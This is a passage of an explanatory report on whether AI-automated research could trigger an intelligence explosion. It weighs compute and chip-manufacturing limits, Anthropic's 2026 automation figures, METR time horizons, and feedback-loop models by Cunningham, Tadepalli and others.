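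Their model has two parts. In the first, the time horizon Y depends on training compute T multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

growth of Y = γ · (growth of T + growth of A)

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1 per cent. The second part is the usual equation for research, with one important change. Research effort consists entirely of experimental compute, E, so additional researchers make no difference, whether they are people or AI systems. In the long run this gives

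growth of A = r · growth of E

where r is the return to research effort. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, the two equations combine into

growth of Y = γ · (1 + r) · growth of compute

Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. With the paper's values, γ = 0.454 and r = 0.95, a tenfold increase in both kinds of compute lengthens the horizon nearly eightfold.

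To test whether γ stays constant, the team compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, in which the training method hardly changes. A single value of γ for both families explained about 91 per cent of the variation in time horizon, and 95 per cent after correcting for models trained on too much or too little text for their size. The largest models gained somewhat less than the fit predicts. Many of the time horizons were estimated from other benchmarks, and the team does not consider the test decisive.

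The team based its forecast on OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. In that projection, compute grows at about its past rate until 2028 and more slowly afterwards. The team assumed that growth after 2030 stays at the 2029 to 2030 rate.

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability | 2 years |
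| One-month tasks at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks at 80% reliability | 7 years |
| One-week tasks at 50% reliability, if γ falls as compute grows | 7 years |

Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them falls in the slow period. If growth halves in 2028, a milestone that was one year away takes two years to reach, and one that was four years away takes eight.

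The dates now look less reliable than the relationship between them. OpenAI has since enlarged its compute plan, and if it spends the planned amount, the slowdown should come later or be milder. The old trend is also an average over six years, and a faster trend would make every date earlier.

The assumption about researchers matters most. Whitfill and colleagues state that their model rules out a software-driven explosion, so the forecast applies only until one begins and cannot be evidence that none will. When they added human staff to the research equation, halving the growth of compute reduced the growth of the time horizon by about 45 per cent instead of 50. That version has an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, but its staff grows only 1.6-fold a year, so it does not represent the addition of millions of AI researchers.

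In its original paper on time horizons, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR expected limits on compute to slow the trend only somewhat, because companies would invest more in algorithms. It also expected substantial automation of AI research once horizons reached tens of hours, so AI would be able to do one-month tasks sooner. On this view, the slowdown in hardware and the speed-up in research would happen at around the same time, and the net effect would depend on how well AI labour can replace experiments.

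### Better chips from the same factories

AI systems can increase the supply of computing power without any new construction by designing chips that get more computing out of each wafer and each watt. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve has already found a simpler version of an arithmetic circuit, which Google adopted for a forthcoming AI chip. A chip design that needs less memory for the same work would also ease the worst shortage, which is of memory.

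Chip design can strongly affect how many AI agents the world can run. Epoch AI estimates that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026, while raw computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. Running agents depends heavily on how fast a chip can move data to and from memory, so newer chips are better at this than their arithmetic speed suggests. A company would also need this kind of capacity to run millions of AI researchers.

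A new design improves only the chips made after it. Suppose total computing power would grow from 1 unit to 2.5 in a year, with new chips providing the extra 1.5. If a better design doubles the computing power of every new chip, they provide 3 units and the total reaches 4. That is 60 per cent more than it would have been, and the benefit approaches a full doubling only as later chips outnumber the old ones.

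A new chip design also has to be manufactured. Engineers make a set of masks, the stencils for each layer, then produce test chips, correct mistakes and start volume production. AI could shorten the design and much of the checking, but each trip through the plant still takes three or four months. An explosion driven by better designs would avoid the years it takes to build a chip plant and some of the wait for power, but each cycle would still take about a year at best.

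### Software and hardware together

Automated research on software and on chips can also reinforce each other. Better software makes the AI researchers who design chips more productive, and better chips let a company run more experiments and more AI researchers on software. For two technologies, each too weak to sustain its own acceleration, the condition that Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek derived in 2026 for networks of such loops comes down to

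m · n > (1 − s) · (1 − h)

Each letter is a percentage effect of a 1 per cent improvement.

- Better software speeds up further software research by s.
- Better hardware speeds up further hardware research by h.
- Better hardware speeds up software research by m.
- Better software speeds up hardware research by n.

Suppose, for illustration, that s = 0.6 and h = 0.5. Progress in either technology alone would fizzle out, because both values are below 1. The right-hand side is 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. If m and n are both 0.4, their product is 0.16, which is below 0.20, so the combination fizzles out too. If both are 0.5, the product is 0.25 and progress accelerates. Showing that software research alone cannot sustain an explosion therefore does not show that software and chip research together cannot.

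Chan and colleagues note that nobody has data on which research tasks will resist automation or how much they would slow progress.

The condition does not include time, and the hardware half of the loop is slow. In Burtsev's terms, a gain that multiplies by 1.5 each round grows 2.25-fold in a year if a round takes six months, as it might for software. If each round requires a new data centre and takes two years, the same gain grows by only 22 per cent a year. Combined feedback can therefore make an explosion possible where software alone would fail, but an explosion that depends on hardware has to wait for manufacturing, and also for construction once existing plants and sites are full.

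### The chips that already exist

A software-driven explosion requires no construction, which is partly why Chan and colleagues focus on it. They point out that once AI research is fully automated, even today's rate of efficiency gains would expand the automated workforce 100-fold within months or years, whereas the number of American researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

At present rates, software's advantage over hardware is modest. Software efficiency would grow 100-fold in about two and a half years if it doubled every 4.5 months, or in nearly four and a half years if it doubled every 8 months. The stock of chips, growing 2.5-fold a year, would take five years. Software and hardware differ mainly in how they respond to faster research. If AI systems did research ten times as fast, software might improve several times as fast within weeks, while the number of chips delivered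 that year would depend on orders placed long before.

Those earlier orders would help even a short explosion. At 2.5-fold a year, the world's stock of chips grows about 3.7-fold in 17 months, so calculations that hold the stock fixed somewhat understate the compute a developer would have. This growth would probably not remove the shortage of compute for experiments, though, because the workforce would have grown several thousandfold.

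Whether the installed chips are enough depends mainly on whether useful experiments must get larger as frontier models do, and on how many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs. Knowing how long construction takes does not answer either question. If experiments must get larger, the developer would still soon have to wait for more hardware.

It could still get more chips without building anything, by taking over someone else's. Five cloud companies held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The chips' owners would want a high price, because demand for running models appears to be growing much faster than capacity, according to a May 2026 estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Such transfers already happen between rivals. Colossus 1, the Memphis site that held the world record when it opened in 2024, still belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly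 xAI), but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

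## What measurements in 2026 say about acceleration

Measurements can test whether the shortages of compute, data, time and money hold back AI progress. If they do, AI systems can take over more and more of the research while progress speeds up only a little, because both human and AI researchers must wait for experiments, training runs and chips. If they don't, progress should speed up as automation spreads, and by more than growth in compute can explain.

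Measures of automation rose steeply in 2026. It is harder to tell whether AI itself is improving faster, because compute also grew. The most explicit estimate combining the two kinds of evidence puts the feedback at slightly over half the strength it needs to sustain itself, with a very large margin of error.

### How much of the research AI systems do

Anthropic has published several measures of how much of its research and engineering Claude models have taken over. The last row of the table is a later Anthropic figure that Chan and colleagues report.

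| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of newly merged code written by Claude | low single digits (before February 2025) | over 80% (May) |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day | 1× (2024) | 8× (second quarter) |
| Research staff's estimate of their output, against working without AI | no figure | 4× (March) |
| Success rate on the most open-ended programming tasks | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May) |
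| Share of research and development that Claude carries out with only high-level supervision | 1% (early 2026) | 26% (August) |

Most of these figures measure who does the work, and they can rise a lot without AI improving any faster. Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it counts quantity and ignores quality. The fourfold figure is the median answer from 130 employees, who had to imagine doing the same projects without AI, and the company expects the true gain to be somewhat lower. A Claude model judged the success rates. For the 26 per cent figure, Anthropic divided its work on models into 378 categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far Claude had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders cannot check the ratings.

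Slow code review also cancels some of the gain from writing code faster. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, people at Anthropic can no longer review code as fast as Claude writes it. By Amdahl's law, if review took a quarter of the time needed for each change, instant code-writing would make the whole process at most four times as fast. AI may help with review too. Anthropic estimates that an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its chatbot's website.

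Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the model's choice above the researcher's 51 per cent of the time for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview in April 2026. The test favoured the models because the researcher had chosen badly in every case, but the improvement between models is still informative.

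In a longer test, Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two people working for about a week closed 23 per cent of the gap between the lowest and highest expected scores. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic deploys, a difficulty that sceptics expect when researchers rely on small experiments.

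Results from other tests are mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced people finish in hours or days, according to Chan and colleagues.

Anthropic argues that progress would accelerate even if Claude never learned to choose research directions well, because each person could direct far more work. That follows if people's time is the scarce input, but if chips for experiments are scarcer, a researcher who directs ten times as many agents would mostly have more experiments waiting to run.

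### Whether AI is improving faster

METR's time horizon at 50 per cent reliability is the most common evidence that progress has sped up. Claude Opus 3 managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks of 12 hours two years later, a 180-fold increase.

The doubling time for the length of tasks AI can complete depends on the starting date. METR's data give 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days from 2023 onwards, and Chan and colleagues estimate about three months since 2024. They note that if the most recent trend continued, by mid-2028 AI could complete tasks that take people several months.

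This speed-up began too early for AI-written code to have caused it. Lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024, and Claude wrote almost none of the company's code until early 2025. Other explanations fit the dates better. Sales of AI chips surged in 2023, which gave researchers more compute for experiments in the following years, and the first reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

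Time horizons also became less useful as a measure just as automation rose. METR could say only that Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, because it had too few long tasks to test the model properly. Time horizons therefore cannot yet show whether the heavy use of AI agents in 2026 sped up progress.

Growth in compute accounts for much of the trend. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that software produced 46 per cent of the growth in time horizons and compute the rest. If training compute had stopped growing and software had kept its pace, the horizon would have doubled about every 285 days since 2023, instead of every 131. Doubling would probably have taken even longer, since researchers used the growing supply of chips to develop the software.

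The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has the same problem, but its relation to compute makes the effect easier to calculate. The 4.5 points that a doubling of training compute or algorithmic efficiency adds, on the estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, correspond to 6.5 points for each rise of 1 in the natural logarithm, so

points gained per year = 6.5 × (growth of compute + growth of efficiency)

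with both growth rates in logarithms. Suppose that training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold.

| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly growth in efficiency | ECI points gained per year |
|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 3-fold | 17.6 |
| 5-fold | 9-fold | 24.7 |
| 15-fold | 3-fold | 24.7 |
| none | 3-fold | 7.1 |

Efficiency that grows ninefold a year doubles twice as fast as efficiency that grows threefold, so the second row represents a twofold acceleration in algorithms. That acceleration would make the index rise only 40 per cent faster. A developer could produce the same rise by tripling the growth of its training compute, and companies have published very little about training compute since 2024. A faster rise in the index would therefore be weak evidence of a feedback loop unless companies also disclosed how much compute they had used.

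Anthropic's models do not show an unexplained rise. The 16-point rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4.8 took between 14 and 17 months, or 11 to 14 points a year. That is less than the 17.6 points in the first row, which includes no feedback from AI researchers. The comparison gives no support for a strong feedback loop, but it cannot rule out a weak one, because Anthropic's compute may have grown more slowly than fivefold a year.

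### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the loop itself. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if human staff and compute stopped growing, which they call a self-sustaining acceleration. Their condition is

r · e · c > 1

Here r is the returns to research effort, e is the proportional rise in research effort when AI gains one ECI point, and c is the number of ECI points AI gains when the logarithm of efficiency rises by 1.

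They set r to 1, the value that follows from Ho's 2024 estimate for pre-training if research effort has also grown threefold a year. For c, they use the 6.5 points from the relation between the index and compute.

The condition then holds if e is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so the loop would sustain itself if switching to the newer model made Anthropic's research about 15 per cent more productive.

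No study has measured e. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported. They spread that gain evenly over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives a compound gain of 9 per cent per point. Research effort would have had to rise about twelvefold over the same 16 points to reach the threshold.

With the estimated values, r · e · c is about 0.56. A feedback loop of that strength fades if the numbers of people and chips stop growing, but it can still speed up progress while they grow. A 1 per cent rise in research effort eventually makes algorithms 1 per cent more efficient. The resulting improvement in AI researchers adds another 0.56 per cent, the next round 0.31 per cent, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 per cent. If the values stayed constant, progress would settle at a little over twice its speed without the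 feedback. A doubling of the pace would therefore not prove that an intelligence explosion had begun.

### How weak the estimate is

Small changes in the assumptions move the result above or below the threshold. The growth rates in the table are continuous, as is the 15 per cent figure.

| Assumption | Gain per point needed | Gain per point estimated |
|---|---|---|
| As published | 15% | 9% |
| Efficiency grows 1.5-fold a year, as at small scale | 42% | 9% |
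| Efficiency grows 10-fold a year, Ho's estimate of 2026 | 7% | 9% |
| Staff became twice as productive instead of four times | 15% | 4% |
| Labour accounts for a third of research effort and compute for the rest | 15% | 3% |
| The whole fourfold gain came with the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |

The table includes two ways for the loop to pass the threshold. One is the tenfold estimate of efficiency growth, which probably makes r too high. The other, which deserves more weight, is a rise in e. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to happen as models improve, and point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can be much smaller than the gain from the latest ones.

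Several weaknesses bias the calculation in the opposite direction. In a METR survey, technical workers reported becoming 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the fourfold gain reported at Anthropic. Making staff four times as productive also does not make research four times as fast if experiments stay as scarce. The calculation applies the gain reported with Mythos Preview to the score of a different model, Claude Opus 4.8. If many algorithmic gains appear only in larger training runs, better algorithms add fewer than 6.5 points at fixed compute, which raises the threshold.

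Cunningham and colleagues suggest a second way to estimate e that does not rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running it for longer implies that one ECI point is equivalent to about 15 to 30 per cent more AI researchers. A company's gain in research effort from each point is this percentage multiplied by the share of its research budget spent on running AI researchers. If the figure is 30 per cent, that share would have to be about half for the loop to reach the threshold. Even spending the entire budget this way would fall just short if the figure is 15 per cent.

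Nobody outside the companies knows the share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments, although it has grown very fast. Two of them, Whitfill and Cunningham, call the whole calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

### Better AI researchers and cheaper ones

The calibration also treats every ECI point alike, whatever kind of improvement produced it. A new model may do research tasks that earlier models could not, or do the same tasks as earlier models at lower cost. Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI argues in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that a software-driven explosion needs both kinds of improvement, and that neither can replace the other.

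In the usual feedback equation, researchers are interchangeable, so enough weak ones can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli's counterexample is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. No number of first-year computer science students would plausibly do better AI research than he does.

Tadepalli divides research into many tasks, all of which are necessary. Capability, α, is the share of them that AI can do. Efficiency is the amount of work that a given quantity of inference compute produces on those tasks. If AI labour became unlimited, people would still have to do the remaining tasks, and research output could not exceed

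L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

where L is the output of the human staff working alone and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, the full model gives the following multiples of what people would achieve by themselves.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour 10 times human labour | AI labour 1,000 times human labour | Unlimited AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
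| 25% | 2.0× | 2.1× | 2.1× |
| 50% | 4.3× | 5.8× | 5.9× |
| 80% | 9.9× | 52× | 62× |
| 95% | 11× | 510× | 2,200× |

Cheaper AI labour produces almost no acceleration when AI can do only a quarter of the tasks, and a wider range of abilities adds little when AI labour is scarce, because the same chips then have to cover more kinds of work. Two companies could therefore report the same rise in the share of work that is automated but accelerate by very different amounts, depending on how much AI labour they could afford to run.

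Tadepalli derives a separate condition for each kind of progress. For efficiency, the ratio is

growth of efficiency / growth of research effort = 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

and it has to exceed 1. The relevant efficiency is the cost of running models, since that determines how many AI researchers a company can afford. The best direct evidence comes from prices of openly available models between April 2024 and November 2025. After an adjustment for better hardware, the compute needed to reach a fixed score on a set of science questions fell 3.2-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 6.8. Tadepalli combines this with three estimates of training efficiency to get 0.92, or about 2.5-fold a year. Using the price data alone would raise the ratio to about 1.4, while using only gains that appear at every scale of training would lower it to 0.1.

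For capability, the ratio is 3.45, well above the required 1. No one has a complete list of research tasks, so Tadepalli infers the automated share from time horizons. In METR's test suite, tasks become rarer at a steady rate as they get longer, and each doubling of the horizon makes about 60 per cent of the remaining work automatable. He counts only the horizon growth that software produced.

This second ratio may be much too high, because METR's tasks may not have the same mix of lengths as real research. As a rough check, Anthropic reports that the share of work Claude did not lead fell from 99 to 74 per cent in about five months of 2026, while the method based on time horizons implies a fall to around 35 per cent. Substituting Anthropic's rate lowers the capability ratio from 3.45 to about 1. The share of work Claude leads may understate what it can do, because a company may be slow to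 hand work over, and the figures cover only five months at one company. Still, capability may be much closer to its threshold than the central estimate suggests.

To allow for the uncertainty, Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations of plausible values.

| Result | Share of combinations |
|---|---|
| Both conditions hold, so progress accelerates | 49% |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37% |
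| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7% |
| Neither does | 7% |

Tadepalli warns that 49 per cent is not the probability of an explosion. The model leaves out experimental compute, which many sceptics consider the most serious limit, and adding it would presumably lower the figure. The model also assumes that people always keep some tasks, and it does not account for the possibility that AI could judge research directions better than any person. It may therefore miss ways an explosion could happen.

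No combination in the fifth with the slowest growth in efficiency produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fifth with the fastest growth did. Learning this growth rate would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning all the other inputs together. A developer could calculate it from its own records by tracking how much compute successive models need to complete a fixed set of research tasks.

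### How researchers read the evidence

Chan and colleagues conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold for an intelligence explosion, but that gains from newer systems are probably approaching it. They cite the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues for this, so it is not a second measurement. They add that rapid automation will probably keep narrowing the gap. It may, but if a company automates more of its coding while experiments remain just as scarce, each further step of automation would add less.

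The group also warns that the returns to research effort may be lower than the historical figures if the stock of chips is fixed, or higher because those figures mostly leave out post-training and better tools around the model.

In a pilot study that METR published in August 2025, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an outstanding record of prediction, gave an 8 per cent chance. Both groups answered before AI systems wrote most of the code at the leading companies, so their estimates may be out of date.

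The same is true of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed in 2025. Twenty of the 25 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Most expected coding assistants to turn gradually into autonomous AI developers, but they disagreed about what would happen next. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies, who know more about the companies' work but also have a stake in its success.

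Some of what the interviewees expected first has nearly happened. One described an early stage in which a tool like Claude Code would make him five times as fast at coding, and half a year later Anthropic's research staff reported a fourfold gain in output. Four interviewees proposed tracking the length of tasks AI can complete, from one or two hours at the time to research projects of 40 hours or more. By spring 2026 METR had measured at least 16 hours on software tasks, and it needed longer tests to measure any higher.
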